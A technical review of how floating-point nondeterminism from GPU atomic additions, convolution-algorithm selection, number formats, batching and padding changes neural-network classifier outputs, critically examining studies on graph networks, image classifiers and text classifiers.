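In their 2024 paper, Shanmugavelu and colleagues used 10,000 runs on an NVIDIA H100 to test the operations that PyTorch's documentation listed as nondeterministic. Only nine produced varying outputs. The researchers measured the relative difference between two outputs, averaged over all elements. The highest average was 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ for index_add, which adds rows of numbers into shared cells, 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ for scatter_reduce, which is related to scatter_add_, and 0.5 × 10⁻⁶ for a cumulative sum. Input size mattered most, since a larger input gives the threads more chances to run in a different order.

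They then trained 1,000 copies of a two-layer GraphSAGE on CORA under each combination of deterministic and nondeterministic settings.

| Training | Prediction | Share of outputs that changed | Average relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | 0 | 0 |
| Deterministic | Nondeterministic | 12% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nondeterministic | Deterministic | 16% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Nondeterministic | Nondeterministic | 21% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

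Only the second row isolates the effect of nondeterminism during prediction, because nondeterministic training produces models with different parameters. The experiment measured scores and did not count changed labels.

Removing the variation slowed the computation. A deterministic index_add took 161 microseconds instead of 13, and a GraphSAGE prediction took 3.9 milliseconds instead of 2.2. Requesting a deterministic result from scatter_reduce produced an error. A year later, Shanmugavelu and colleagues still doubted that graph networks could be made deterministic without losing too much speed or function.

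That now looks too pessimistic. PyTorch's deterministic setting covers scatter_reduce (for sums and means) as well as scatter_add_ and index_add. PyTorch Geometric also has a way to avoid atomic additions, which predates the 2025 experiment. It stores the edges as a sparse matrix, which records only nonzero entries, and replaces the separate messages with a matrix multiplication. This generally works if a message doesn't depend on the node that receives it, as in GraphSAGE.

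### Ten thousand passes over 500 papers

The main experiment, from the 2025 paper by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, used a ten-layer GraphSAGE in fp32 on an H100. They trained 100 models on CORA for 25 epochs (passes through the training data), and each model then classified 500 held-out papers 10,000 times. To isolate the effect of atomic additions, they prevented the software from switching kernels. They counted a paper as wrong if any of the 10,000 passes misclassified it.

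The experiment had four conditions. The first was deterministic and replaced scatter_reduce with a deterministic version of index_add. The deterministic version is essential because index_add also uses atomic additions by default, according to a user in a PyTorch forum thread about the two operations. The second condition was nondeterministic and kept the library's usual code. In the third, a search procedure looked for an order of addition that would make the model err. In the fourth, a second program multiplied matrices on the same GPU, with a matrix size chosen to disturb the order of addition. A paper counted as flipped in this condition if the model misclassified it in at least 75% of 1,000 passes.

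The table gives the average number of papers classified correctly out of 500, with the standard deviation. It includes results for inputs altered by random noise or by a targeted attack, which looks for a small change that moves an input toward the decision boundary. The number after each type of alteration is its strength.

| Input | Deterministic | Nondeterministic | Learned order | Competing workload |
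|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 11 | 402 ± 8 | 403 ± 8 |
| Random noise, 0.00001 | 405 ± 8 | 405 ± 8 | 403 ± 10 | 403 ± 10 |
| Random noise, 0.0001 to 0.01 | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 9 | 405 ± 9 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 402 ± 9 | 402 ± 9 | 383 ± 18 | 389 ± 20 |
| Targeted attack, 0.01 | 316 ± 9 | 316 ± 10 | 298 ± 21 | 303 ± 21 |

Ordinary reordering caused almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. Both averages are 405, so the loss is less than about one paper in 500, counting even a single error in 10,000 passes. The first two columns also have the same average for each of the 21 kinds of input in the full results, which include two other attacks.

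That agreement allows a tighter estimate. Suppose reordering reduced the number of papers each model classifies correctly by δ on average, where δ is less than 1. The two rounded averages would then differ in roughly a fraction δ of the rows. The chance that all 21 rows agree is about (1 − δ)²¹, which drops below 5% when δ exceeds 0.13. The average loss is therefore probably below 0.13 papers in 500, or about one in 4,000. This estimate is rough because the rows share the same papers and are not fully independent.

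Under this counting rule, a paper that is sometimes classified correctly and sometimes misclassified always counts against the model, so opposite flips can't cancel out as they can in ordinary test accuracy. The rule misses flips between two wrong classes, so some of the about 95 papers out of 500 that were misclassified in the deterministic condition may have flipped unnoticed.

### What the plus-or-minus figures measure

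The plus-or-minus figures are standard deviations over the 100 trained models, so they can't show that the prediction for any input flips. Shanmugavelu and colleagues cite the "large errors" for unaltered inputs as a sign that these inputs are vulnerable to reordering, but the deterministic column also has a spread of 9 papers, even though each of those models gives the same answer on every pass.

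The models started from identical parameters and used fixed random seeds, so the differences between them presumably came from atomic additions during training. If so, changes in the order of addition shifted accuracy by about 9 papers in 500 during training and had almost no effect on accuracy during prediction. Only the effect during prediction involves flips, because the training effect is a difference between models with different parameters.

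For *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022) trained 50 copies of each of two graph networks from different starting parameters. The copies had nearly the same accuracy, but on most datasets two copies of the same network disagreed on 3% to 4% of the nodes. Regularly retraining a classifier is therefore likely to change some of its predictions, even if each trained model's predictions are exactly repeatable.

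In the table, the spread for unaltered inputs is slightly larger in the nondeterministic column (11) than in the deterministic one (9). With equal averages, the extra spread would have to come from large changes in a few models, or the two columns may not have used exactly the same models. Results for individual models would show which explanation is right.

### Searching for the worst order

Repeating a prediction 10,000 times tests only the orders that the GPU happens to use. The third column comes from a method that Shanmugavelu and colleagues call a learnable permutation, which searches directly for a harmful order.

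A permutation matrix can represent an order of addition. It is a square grid with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, and multiplying a list by it rearranges the list. In the graph network, these matrices rearrange the edges before each layer adds up its messages. The model's trained parameters stay fixed.

A permutation can't change gradually, so the method first turns the matrices' entries into fractions between 0 and 1 by adding random numbers from a Gumbel distribution (a standard tool for sampling discrete choices) and applying softmax. Gradient ascent then adjusts these fractions for 1,000 steps to increase the loss, the measure of error that training normally reduces. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items to places, turns the fractions back into a valid permutation. The network classifies the input using that order, and the experimenters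 record whether the label is wrong.

For unaltered inputs, this reduced the average from 405 to 402, so about three papers in 500 had an order that led to an error. The competing workload reduced it to 403. Both results suggest that a few labels depend on the order of addition, but that ordinary repeated runs rarely produce the orders that change them.

The gradient step is harder to justify. In exact arithmetic, every real permutation gives the same sum, and the usual gradient formulas ignore rounding, so the gradient can't show which order rounds unfavorably. It reflects the fractional mixtures, which may give one message too much weight and another too little, and reordering on a GPU never does that. The final check is still sound because it uses a real permutation. But the search may work little better than trying orders at random, which could be tested by comparing it with 1,000 random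 orders.

The paper calls the outcome a worst-case bound, which is too strong. The method isn't guaranteed to find a misclassification, as the paper acknowledges, so a worse order may exist. On the other hand, the method assumes every order is possible, and a GPU may never produce the order it finds.

The paper's own measurements bear on that assumption. On an NVIDIA GH200, Shanmugavelu and colleagues recorded the order in which blocks of threads added their totals to a sum of a million numbers. They compared the orders from different runs using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and close to 0 for unrelated ones. τ ranged from 0.31 to 0.70. At the most common value, about 0.66, about 83% of the pairs of blocks arrived in the same order in both runs. The GPU's orders were therefore far from a random sample of all possible orders.

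Sums in CORA are much shorter, and a GPU could plausibly produce all 12 totals for a node with four neighbors. A learned result may require particular orders at many nodes and in all ten layers at once, which is much less likely. However, the GPU can also add numbers in orders that the search can't produce. The search rearranges edges, which moves whole messages, while the GPU adds each number in a message separately, so the order can differ from one number to the next.

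Even three flips in 500 are surprisingly many for fp32. Suppose the logits are around 1 and the ten-layer network's rounding differences are ten times as large as the two-layer network's, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵. A flip requires m ≤ 2e, so the three papers that flipped would need margins of at most 6 × 10⁻⁵. If margins were spread evenly at that density, all 500 would be below 0.01, which is hard to believe for a classifier with 81% accuracy. Either the ten-layer network's rounding differences are much larger than assumed, or an unusual number of papers have nearly tied top two logits.

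The results with random noise are also puzzling. Weak noise should push about as many papers toward a decision boundary as away from it, so the search should still find about three vulnerable papers. It found two at a strength of 0.00001, none at the next three strengths, and 19 at 0.1. The study describes random attacks as "minimally impacted", which doesn't fit the count of 19. Unless this pattern can be explained, the exact counts in the last two columns deserve less trust than the agreement between the first two.

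### The 4.6% headline

According to the abstract, standard tests that ignore the hardware may overestimate a model's robustness to adversarial attacks by up to 4.6% (the abstract in the August 2025 listing omits the percent sign). In the text, this figure comes from the competing workload combined with a targeted attack of strength 0.01.

The table doesn't support it. In that row, the workload reduces the average from 316 to 303, a loss of 13 papers, which is 4.1% of 316 or 2.6 percentage points of all 500. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the drop before rounding could be at most 4.4%. The learned order gives 298, a drop of 5.7%.

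Either way, the headline result describes inputs that someone had already moved toward a decision boundary, on a GPU running a workload selected to cause errors. In the same row, ordinary reordering leaves the average at 316. For unaltered inputs, the workload reduces the number of correctly classified papers by two, or 0.5%.

Two of the six authors, Shanmugavelu and Christopher Culver, worked at Groq, which makes accelerators that compete with GPUs. In the 2024 paper, whose first author was then at a Groq subsidiary, Shanmugavelu and colleagues state that Groq's chip is deterministic, with every clock cycle of a program planned in advance, and report that it ran GraphSAGE about 30 times as fast as the H100. Groq therefore stood to gain from evidence that GPUs are unreliable. The finding that ordinary reordering had a near-zero effect is more credible because it goes against that interest.

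### Later observations

No one appears to have repeated the GraphSAGE experiment, but later work has found related effects in other models. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) tests networks on pairs of graphs in which certain labels should stay the same. A message-passing network changed such a label in 0.01% of pairs with 16-node graphs and 1.48% of pairs with 64-node graphs. The paper lists these changes as numerical exceptions and notes that the network's scatter operations are nondeterministic. In fp32, the rate for 16-node graphs was 0.00%.

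A second scoring of one test in the same paper is closer to a plain repetition. For the message-passing networks, the count of changed labels differed in 4 of 24 sets of results, by at most two pairs. The counts for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, did not change. This is direct evidence that ordinary reruns can change a graph network's predictions, though only rarely.

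The differences can be much larger in a 16-bit format. *Design-CP* (2026) describes software that designs protein nanoparticles on several GPUs. Each GPU averaged the same numbers with atomic additions, and in bf16 their results differed by about 0.06. Later operations enlarged the differences to about 0.5. Differences of that size in a classifier's logits could reverse margins of up to 1, though this software is not a classifier.

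## Image classifiers on 75 computing platforms

Image classifiers rarely use atomic additions when they predict, so they mostly avoid the variation that affected the graph networks. Their scores can still change when a program restarts or moves to another device. Schlögl and colleagues, who presented their work in December 2023, ran fixed convolutional networks on 75 computing platforms and got up to 26 different outputs for the same image. They used TensorFlow 2.5.0, from 2021, so the exact figures are out of date. They did not determine how many labels changed, but researchers have since counted label changes with newer software.

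### Up to 26 outputs for one image

The study used three trained networks. A small network and an 18-layer ResNet sorted the tiny photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, and a 50-layer ResNet sorted photographs of weeds into nine classes. ResNet is a common design in which some connections skip layers. Every platform ran the same software container with the same parameters and the same three test images per network. Of the 75 platforms, 64 ran the networks on CPUs and 11 on GPUs.

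Schlögl and colleagues compared the final probabilities bit for bit and grouped the platforms that agreed exactly. Depending on the network, the CPU platforms formed between 3 and 16 groups and the GPU platforms between 8 and 10. The largest total was 26 groups, 16 for CPUs and 10 for GPUs, so in that case no CPU matched a GPU. The researchers also report that each GPU had a unique output, but that can't be true of all 11 GPU platforms if they formed at most 10 groups. In the supplementary results, for instance, the GTX 980 and the M60 share a group on the small network.

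The CPUs' results differed because the processors added numbers in different orders. On machines with two cores, the groups for the 18-layer ResNet largely depended on how many numbers each processor can add with one instruction. With more cores, each core gets a smaller share of the work, which can be too small for the widest instructions. The number of groups therefore fell from five on two cores to three on 16 or more. Each CPU gave the same result every time it processed the same image.

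Schlögl and colleagues tested one convolutional layer with 12 combinations of weights and inputs, some of them random, and the platforms fell into the same groups every time. But whether two platforms assign different labels to an image depends heavily on the image.

### Algorithms chosen at the start of a session

On the GPUs, the main cause was the choice of convolution algorithm. TensorFlow times each candidate once at the start of a session and picks the fastest. It runs the candidates on random numbers and repeats the test for each convolutional layer, so one network can use several algorithms. Other work on the machine, like traffic on the data bus, can change which algorithm is fastest.

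Only some differences in algorithm choice changed the results on two GPUs, the GTX 1650 and the RTX 2070. Both used the same algorithms for the first 15 convolutions of the 18-layer ResNet. For the next one, they used two variants of matrix multiplication, which gave identical results because they differ only in whether they store a rearranged copy of the image in memory. For the last three, the RTX 2070 kept using matrix multiplication, while the GTX 1650 switched to the Winograd method, which saves multiplications by transforming the image and the filter first. Their results differed from that point on.

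Outputs can also differ between runs on a single GPU. Schlögl and colleagues classified one image 33 times on an NVIDIA P100, starting a new session each time. They recorded six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs. In some early layers, the GPU used up to three algorithms for the same convolution.

Schlögl and colleagues ran three networks on three images each on 11 GPU platforms. In 39 of the 99 combinations, the output varied between runs on the same platform. It varied for all nine network-image pairs on the V100 and for none on the GTX 1650. The study tested the T4 in both Amazon's and Google's clouds. Five pairs varied in each cloud, but only two of them varied in both. This could be chance, but the study also found that the same GPU can run different algorithms in a different host computer. The count of 39 includes every combination that varied at all and doesn't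 measure how often each one did.

Varying results on a GPU usually suggest a race condition, such as the unordered atomic additions in the graph networks. Schlögl and colleagues ruled this out because every output repeated exactly when they controlled for the causes they had found, such as the choice of algorithm. The P100 results are consistent with this conclusion. A race would probably have produced several outputs for the same sequence of algorithms, but there were fewer outputs than sequences. The conclusion applies only to convolutional networks in this version of TensorFlow.

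Atomic additions and algorithm selection therefore require different tests. Repeating a prediction within one session can reveal the effects of atomic additions, as it did in the dot-product experiment by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, but only restarting the program can reveal a change of algorithm. Two servers with the same GPU could also keep giving different scores for the same photograph, even though each repeats its own score exactly.

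TensorFlow has an option to use the first available algorithm instead of the fastest, which removes this variation on a single GPU. But different GPUs support different algorithms, so their outputs may still differ.

### How deviations pass through the layers

A deviation in an early layer can change the label only if it persists through the later layers. Schlögl and colleagues recorded the output of all 60 layers of the 18-layer ResNet, counting each activation and normalization step as a layer. They measured the remaining precision, the number of leading fraction bits that agree across platforms, which is at most 23 in fp32. For each layer, they took the lowest count among all its values.

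Convolutions introduce most of the deviations, and the platforms' results already fell into distinct groups after the first one. Larger convolutions lose more precision. In tests of single convolutions, the remaining precision fell, eventually to 0, as the number of multiplications rose from a thousand to 100 million.

A remaining precision of 0 can result from a deviation of only one ULP, although the paper interprets it as a deviation of at least a factor of two. For example, the fp32 number just below 1.5 has fraction bits 0111…1 and 1.5 has 1000…0, so they share no leading fraction bits. Such pairs are rare, but a layer with many values is likely to contain one. If every value deviated by one ULP, the lowest count of matching bits would be about ten lower in a layer with a thousand times as many values. Remaining precision therefore overstates the deviations in large layers.

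The same problem may affect a more recent measurement. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small image classifier on a Raspberry Pi 5 with two different kernel libraries. The average remaining precision was 2.6 bits after the first convolution and 15.3 bits at the output. They attribute the rise to later layers smoothing out the noise. But the first convolution produces about a thousand values per filter and the output has only ten, so if they also took the lowest number of bits in each layer, much of the rise may come from later layers having fewer values.

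Counting how many values deviate avoids this problem. ReLU, the most common activation function, sets negative numbers to 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A negative number that differs slightly between platforms therefore becomes 0 on all of them, while positive values keep their full deviations. Schlögl and colleagues examined 12 ReLU layers in the ResNet. Between 71% and 99% of the values differed across platforms before these layers, and between 30% and 61% differed after them. They also trained a version with the sigmoid function, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1 without discarding any. In 10 of its 12 sigmoid layers, more than 70% of the values still differed afterward.

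Pooling layers replace each small block of values with a single value. Max pooling keeps the largest and discards the others along with their deviations. Average pooling uses every value, but deviations in opposite directions partly cancel. Both raised the remaining precision in the ResNet. Its skip connections counteract this because they carry values past some of the layers that would have removed their deviations.

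Deviations can also disappear in a convolution. In one convolutional layer of the ResNet, the number of groups fell, which surprised the researchers because a convolution isn't meant to discard information. Rounding is a likely reason, since two slightly different totals can round to the same number. A new group also appeared in a layer that only rescales its inputs. In an untrained copy of the network, all the platforms agreed completely at one point and then diverged again, so agreement partway through a network doesn't guarantee the same output.

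### Rare flips, but no count

Schlögl and colleagues write that the deviations "rarely cause label flips for natural inputs" and did not show up in test accuracy. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many labels flipped. The main experiment used nine combinations of network and image, far too few to measure a rate. Even if no label had changed on any platform, the true share of images whose label flips on at least one platform could have been as high as 28% at the 95% confidence level.

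An example in the conference slides of Schlögl and colleagues shows why hardware differences don't change the labels of most photographs. The classifier gives an image a probability of 0.98742348 for "shirt" on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. These figures are probably only illustrative, because neighboring fp32 numbers of this size are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which is more than the difference between them. The researchers had to search for a synthetic image close to the decision boundary to get different labels. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, likewise constructed inputs that get different labels with different mathematical libraries.

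The number of distinct outputs is a poor guide to the risk of a changed prediction. When Schlögl and colleagues converted the 18-layer ResNet to fp16, 14 CPU platforms produced three distinct outputs, compared with nine in fp32. But neighboring fp16 numbers are 8,192 times as far apart as neighboring fp32 numbers, so fp16 outputs that differ can differ by much more.

### Later counts on ordinary photographs

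The best count so far comes from *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026), which compared the labels that four image classifiers gave to 7,854 unaltered photographs from 20 classes. The reference labels came from PyTorch on a CPU in fp32, processing one image at a time. The table shows how many labels changed under other conditions.

| Condition | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet B0 | ResNet 50 | DeiT tiny |
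|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same program again | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPU, fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other inference software, fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPU, TF32 allowed | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| GPU, fp16 | 26 | 20 | 10 | 11 |

Batches of 32 and a single CPU thread also changed no labels. Moving from CPU to GPU in fp32 therefore caused no flips in 31,416 decisions. If those decisions were independent, the flip rate would be below about one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Across all the fp32 conversions to other software, no logit changed by more than 0.0045. Since a flip requires m ≤ 2e, only images with a margin of 0.009 or less could have flipped.

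Running in fp16 changed about one decision in 470, and TF32 changed about one in 1,700. Both formats keep 10 fraction bits of each number being multiplied, but TF32 keeps the results in fp32, which probably explains why it changed fewer decisions. Most of these changes presumably come from the coarser format rather than a different order of addition. The TF32 changes can still surprise a user who believes the model is running in fp32, because TensorRT, the NVIDIA software in this test, allows TF32 by default.

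Smaller tests on other devices agree with the fp32 result. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran the same ResNet-50 file on processors from a Raspberry Pi, an Intel desktop and two other small boards, and on the GPU of one of those boards. In fp32, every pair that Shin compared agreed on all 1,000 labels. Shin calls the predictions bit-identical, but the counts cover only labels, so the underlying scores may have differed. When Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra switched kernel libraries, the scores changed for all 1,000 images without changing any labels. Finding no flips in 1,000 images is still consistent with a flip rate of up to 0.3%.

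### Converted models and changed images

Much larger disagreements appear when developers convert a model to INT8, a format of 8-bit integers that phones and other small devices often use. Each number can then take at most 256 values, and the converter usually uses sample images to choose their spacing. The converted model has different parameters, so a changed label doesn't count as a flip in the sense used here.

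Rane found that the four INT8 conversions that preserved an image classifier's accuracy still changed between 2.4% and 4.1% of its labels. A ResNet 50 was at the upper end of that range, with about 320 labels changed, although its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. The conversion corrected 102 errors, introduced 114, and replaced one wrong label with another in the remaining hundred or so cases. Repeating the conversion with different sample images produced a model that disagreed with the first converted model on 3.4% of the photographs.

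Moving a finished INT8 model to another device changes the hardware but not the file or its parameters. Integer addition is exact as long as the total doesn't overflow, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Schlögl and colleagues cite earlier work in which integer arithmetic removed all deviations. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran two larger networks on two Raspberry Pi models, and the outputs for 500 images also matched byte for byte.

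Shin, however, found that devices with different integer kernels agreed on only 958 to 965 of 1,000 labels for the same INT8 file. The only pair with the same kernel agreed on all 1,000. The likely cause is a step after the addition, when the kernel rescales each exact total and rounds it to 8 bits. One of the disagreeing pairs was an ARM Cortex-A53 and a Cortex-A76, two processor designs that Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also tested, so their title claims too much. INT8 results match across devices if the kernels round the same way. The roughly 4% of labels that changed in Shin's test are real flips, but the order of addition did not cause them.

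Two phones photographing the same object can give their classifiers different pixels. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) attributes much of the disagreement between devices to image compression and to the processors that turn raw sensor data into a picture. Rane avoided these differences in input by preparing every image once and giving each program the same numbers.

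Comparisons between manufacturers can mix the effects of rounding with those of software faults. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran 100,000 artificially assembled networks on accelerators from five companies. Agreement with an NVIDIA GPU ranged from 86% on a Mac to 99.8% on an AMD GPU. The researchers used random inputs and checked whether the output numbers matched within a small tolerance, so these figures don't show how often a label changed. They traced many of the discrepancies to faulty operations and to different treatment of exceptional values, which can produce far larger errors than rounding does.

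## Text classifiers served in batches of different sizes

Rane's image classifiers gave the same fp32 labels when the batch grew from 1 photograph to 32. Batch size also varies throughout the day for text classifiers on a server. For example, a moderation tool may process a comment alone at night and with 255 others at noon. Texts also vary in length, so the other texts in a batch can affect a prediction in a second way.

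Kasa and colleagues ran the largest test of this in October 2026. They trained 180 text classifiers, kept the parameters and the texts fixed, and changed one serving setting at a time. Batch size alone changed no labels in fp32 but several hundred in bf16. Two other effects also changed many labels, and someone who sees only the outputs can't distinguish them from a change in the order of addition.

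### Four designs and a control

The 180 classifiers combine four designs, five datasets, three sizes and three random seeds. Three of the datasets (SST-2, SST-5 and IMDb) contain film reviews, the fourth contains news articles, and the fifth contains short messages sorted by emotion. The smallest networks have one layer and the largest have 12. Kasa and colleagues based their main averages on the 158 classifiers whose validation accuracy exceeded 1.15 times chance. This threshold is low, at 57.5% for two equally common classes.

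A discriminative classifier processes the text in one pass and computes one logit per class. This study uses a version of BERT, a transformer that processes the whole text at once. A fully generative classifier estimates how probable the text would be if it belonged to each class. The study's version uses GPT-2, a language model that predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. The program puts a marker for one class in front of the text, adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens, and repeats this for every other class. It then predicts the class with the highest total.

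This takes one pass per class, but *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes generative classifiers as better suited to small training sets. The two remaining designs learn to predict tokens but read the label from a single position, so they need only one pass.

As a control, Kasa and colleagues repeated predictions with the same inputs and settings. The logits matched bit for bit every time, including in all 2,304 comparisons of a separate GPU check in fp32, fp16 and bf16. Any difference that appears after a setting changes must therefore come from that change.

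### Why generative classifiers add up more error

Suppose a new batch size changes the log-probability of each token by at most ε. For a text of L tokens, the total for one class can change by up to Lε, and the gap between two classes by up to

2Lε.

A discriminative classifier takes its logits from one position, so the limit is 2e, without the factor L. The factor L is for the worst case, where every token's error has the same sign. Independent errors would partly cancel, so their total would grow roughly with the square root of L.

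Kasa and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting 256 IMDb reviews to between 32 and 256 tokens and classifying them in batches of 1 and 32. In bf16, the largest logit difference rose from 0.41 for the shortest versions to 1.53 for the longest. It grew by a factor of 3.7 when the number of tokens grew by a factor of 8. Independent errors would be expected to give a factor of 2.8, and the worst case is 8. The number of changed labels rose from 2 to 7, which could easily be chance. In fp32, the differences stayed near 10⁻⁴ and no label changed at any length.

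In a side-by-side test in bf16, changing the batch size moved the generative classifier's logits by up to 0.447 and the discriminative classifier's by up to 0.03125. The smaller figure equals the gap between neighboring bf16 numbers from 4 to 8, so it could be a single rounding step.

### Batch size in fp32 and bf16

In fp32, Kasa and colleagues found no flips in 226,104 comparisons between batch sizes, and every probability moved by less than 10⁻⁵. With shifts that small, a flip requires the two leading probabilities to lie within 2 × 10⁻⁵ of each other. Even if the gaps between these probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every shift were as large as possible, the whole experiment would produce only about two flips on average, and most of these texts have wide gaps. A text whose classes are almost exactly tied could still flip.

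Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, got the same result with a larger classifier, a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses among named options. Varying the batch size and reordering the texts changed none of its 2,294 decisions in fp32.

In bf16, changing the batch size flipped 375 predictions and moved one text's probabilities by 56.7 percentage points. Kasa and colleagues don't report how many comparisons produced these flips, and they place them in "the movie-review cell", which could mean any of three datasets. If the paper's other figures all describe the same comparisons, the overall flip rate was between 0.18% and about 2.3%, so the flips came from roughly 16,000 to 210,000 comparisons. The lower limit is the flip rate for margins of 0.25 or more, since the rate rose steadily as margins shrank, reaching 30.6% for margins below 0.01. The upper limit follows because about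 95% of the flips were among the 7.1% of comparisons with the smallest margins, and at most 30.6% of those can have flipped.

The paper also reports that no label changed in the group with the widest margins, which contained the 56.7-point shift. This can't be true of the group with margins of 0.25 or more, because its flip rate was 0.18%. About 5% of the 375 flips had margins above 0.46. The remark might refer to a finer grouping, or only to the text with the largest shift. If that text kept its label, it must come from a task with at least three classes. With two classes, the predicted class's probability would be at least 50% both before and after the shift, so it couldn't change by more than 50 points.

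Flips at such margins fit the rule that a flip requires m ≤ 2e, since a margin of 0.9 can disappear if the logits move by up to 0.45. Kasa and colleagues applied the probability version of this rule to the measured shifts and flagged about 660 comparisons, including all 375 flips. The rule was fairly precise, but only because it used shifts that can be measured only after both executions. A simple margin cutoff chosen in advance has to flag many more texts to catch the same flips.

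### How often labels change in smaller tests

Several smaller experiments in bf16 do have a known number of comparisons, and one of them used a language model as a classifier. In *Factorized Context Attention*, Eltahir, Eyad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, multiple-choice questions about novels. The model scored the answer options separately for many short selections from each novel, and a program combined the scores. Processing eight selections at a time instead of one changed 5 of 225 answers, or 6 with a second way of combining the scores. When they repeated the batches of eight for 11 questions, every score was identical.

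| Classifier and task | Classes | Texts or questions | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative GPT-2, SST-2 reviews | 2 | 64 | 2 |
| Generative GPT-2, SST-5 reviews | 5 | 64 | 4 or 5 |
| Generative GPT-2, IMDb reviews cut to 32 tokens | 2 | 256 | 2 |
| Generative GPT-2, IMDb reviews cut to 256 tokens | 2 | 256 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about novels | 4 | 225 | 5 |

These rates run from 0.8% to 7.8%, and most are above the range for the 375 flips. Four of the five rows use the generative design, which is the most exposed. The samples are small, so the rates are only rough estimates.

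The coarse spacing of bf16 values explains Qwen3-4B's flips. According to Eltahir and colleagues, the model's answer logits are so large that neighboring bf16 values are 0.125 apart, and the median change in an option's score was 0.25, or two steps. Some answers became right and others wrong, so the number of correct answers never changed by more than three.

SST-5 grades reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, while SST-2 has only two classes. Predicted labels flipped about twice as often on SST-5 as on SST-2, although the logits moved only about half as far. Since the expected flip rate is proportional to the density of near-ties times the size of the disturbance, near-ties would have to be about four times as common in SST-5. That is plausible with five grades, but the factor of four is very uncertain because the comparison is based on two flips against four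 or five.

The effect of batch size depends on how many fraction bits the number format has. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) studies classifiers that take a language model's internal values as input. Changing the batch size disturbed those values about one-eighth as much in fp16 as in bf16, which matches the ratio of the formats' rounding steps. For one model from Google's Gemma family, changing the batch size in bf16 disturbed the values slightly more than converting the model from fp32 to bf16 did. A model already converted to bf16 can therefore have another error of about the same size whenever the batch size changes.

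In tests by Kasa and colleagues, converting GPT-2 classifiers from fp32 to bf16 changed 2 of 192 labels, and converting them to fp16 changed none. Rounding errors in fp16 are one eighth as large as in bf16. If label changes fall in proportion, the expected number for fp16 is only 0.25, so finding none is little evidence that fp16 is safe.

### Padding that moves the words

The texts in a batch must be the same length, so the program fills out the shorter ones with meaningless padding tokens. If it pads each batch to the length of its longest text, each text's padding depends on the other texts in the batch. Kasa and colleagues found that changing the padding altered 35,591 of 176,778 GPT-2 labels, or 20.1%. The total covers all 90 GPT-2 classifiers, including weak ones, but the averages for the 158 retained classifiers imply a similar rate of 18% to 24%.

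These label changes come almost entirely from where the padding was placed, not from rounding. GPT-2 adds a learned list of numbers to each token according to its position, and the study put the padding on the left. With ten padding tokens in front, the first word moves from position 1 to position 11 and gets a different list. The network then computes with a different input, so its logits would differ even in exact arithmetic. The label changes are therefore not flips in the sense used here.

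BERT-type classifiers with padding on the right changed none of their 176,778 labels, because the padding did not shift the positions of the words. Two newer models, ModernBERT and Qwen3, encode only the distance between tokens, and neither changed any of its 29,463 labels.

The difference between padding and rounding is especially clear at large logit margins. Among texts with a margin of at least 4, padding still changed 363 of about 121,000 labels. Changing the number format, or moving from the GPU to a CPU, changed none in 3.65 million comparisons at such margins. A confident prediction is therefore fairly safe from rounding but can still change when padding shifts the words' positions.

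Kasa and colleagues then retrained GPT-2 classifiers to number only the real words, so that padding no longer shifted their numbers. None of the 25,986 labels changed with the padding. When they restored the old numbering in the same classifiers, 5,769 labels changed. Numbering only the real words also lets the server use less padding, and throughput rose to 2–2.5 times its previous level.

The fix has to be in place during training. When Kasa and colleagues fine-tuned 15 GPT-2 models from a public pretrained version and applied the fix only afterward, the label changes nearly disappeared, but five of the models gave every text the same label. A classifier that always gives the same label passes any stability test, so such tests need to measure accuracy as well.

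On a working server, batch size and padding usually change together, since a larger batch is more likely to contain a long text. When both varied in simulated traffic, about 1.6% of the generative classifier's labels changed in fp32. Someone who recorded only the batch size could attribute those changes to the order of addition, even though changing batch size alone changed no labels in fp32.

### Other people's requests in 8-bit arithmetic

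In floating point, the content of the other texts had no effect as long as the batch shape stayed the same. Kasa and colleagues swapped the neighboring texts in 1,080 GPU comparisons, and every result was bitwise identical. Moving a text to another row, even at a constant batch size, changed the generative classifier's fp32 logits by about 10⁻⁵ but did not change any labels. This happens because the GPU divides the stacked rows of a batch into tiles, and the order of addition can depend on where in a tile a row falls.

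Some 8-bit software does let the other texts in a batch influence a result. It converts numbers to integers by rounding them to a whole number of steps. With a dynamic scale, the step size is the largest absolute value in the whole batch divided by 127. If the largest value is 12.7, the step is 0.1, and 1.0 becomes exactly ten steps. If another user's text raises the largest value to 15, the step grows to about 0.118, and the software rounds 1.0 to eight steps, or 0.945. The network then computes with a different number even though the first user's text hasn't changed.

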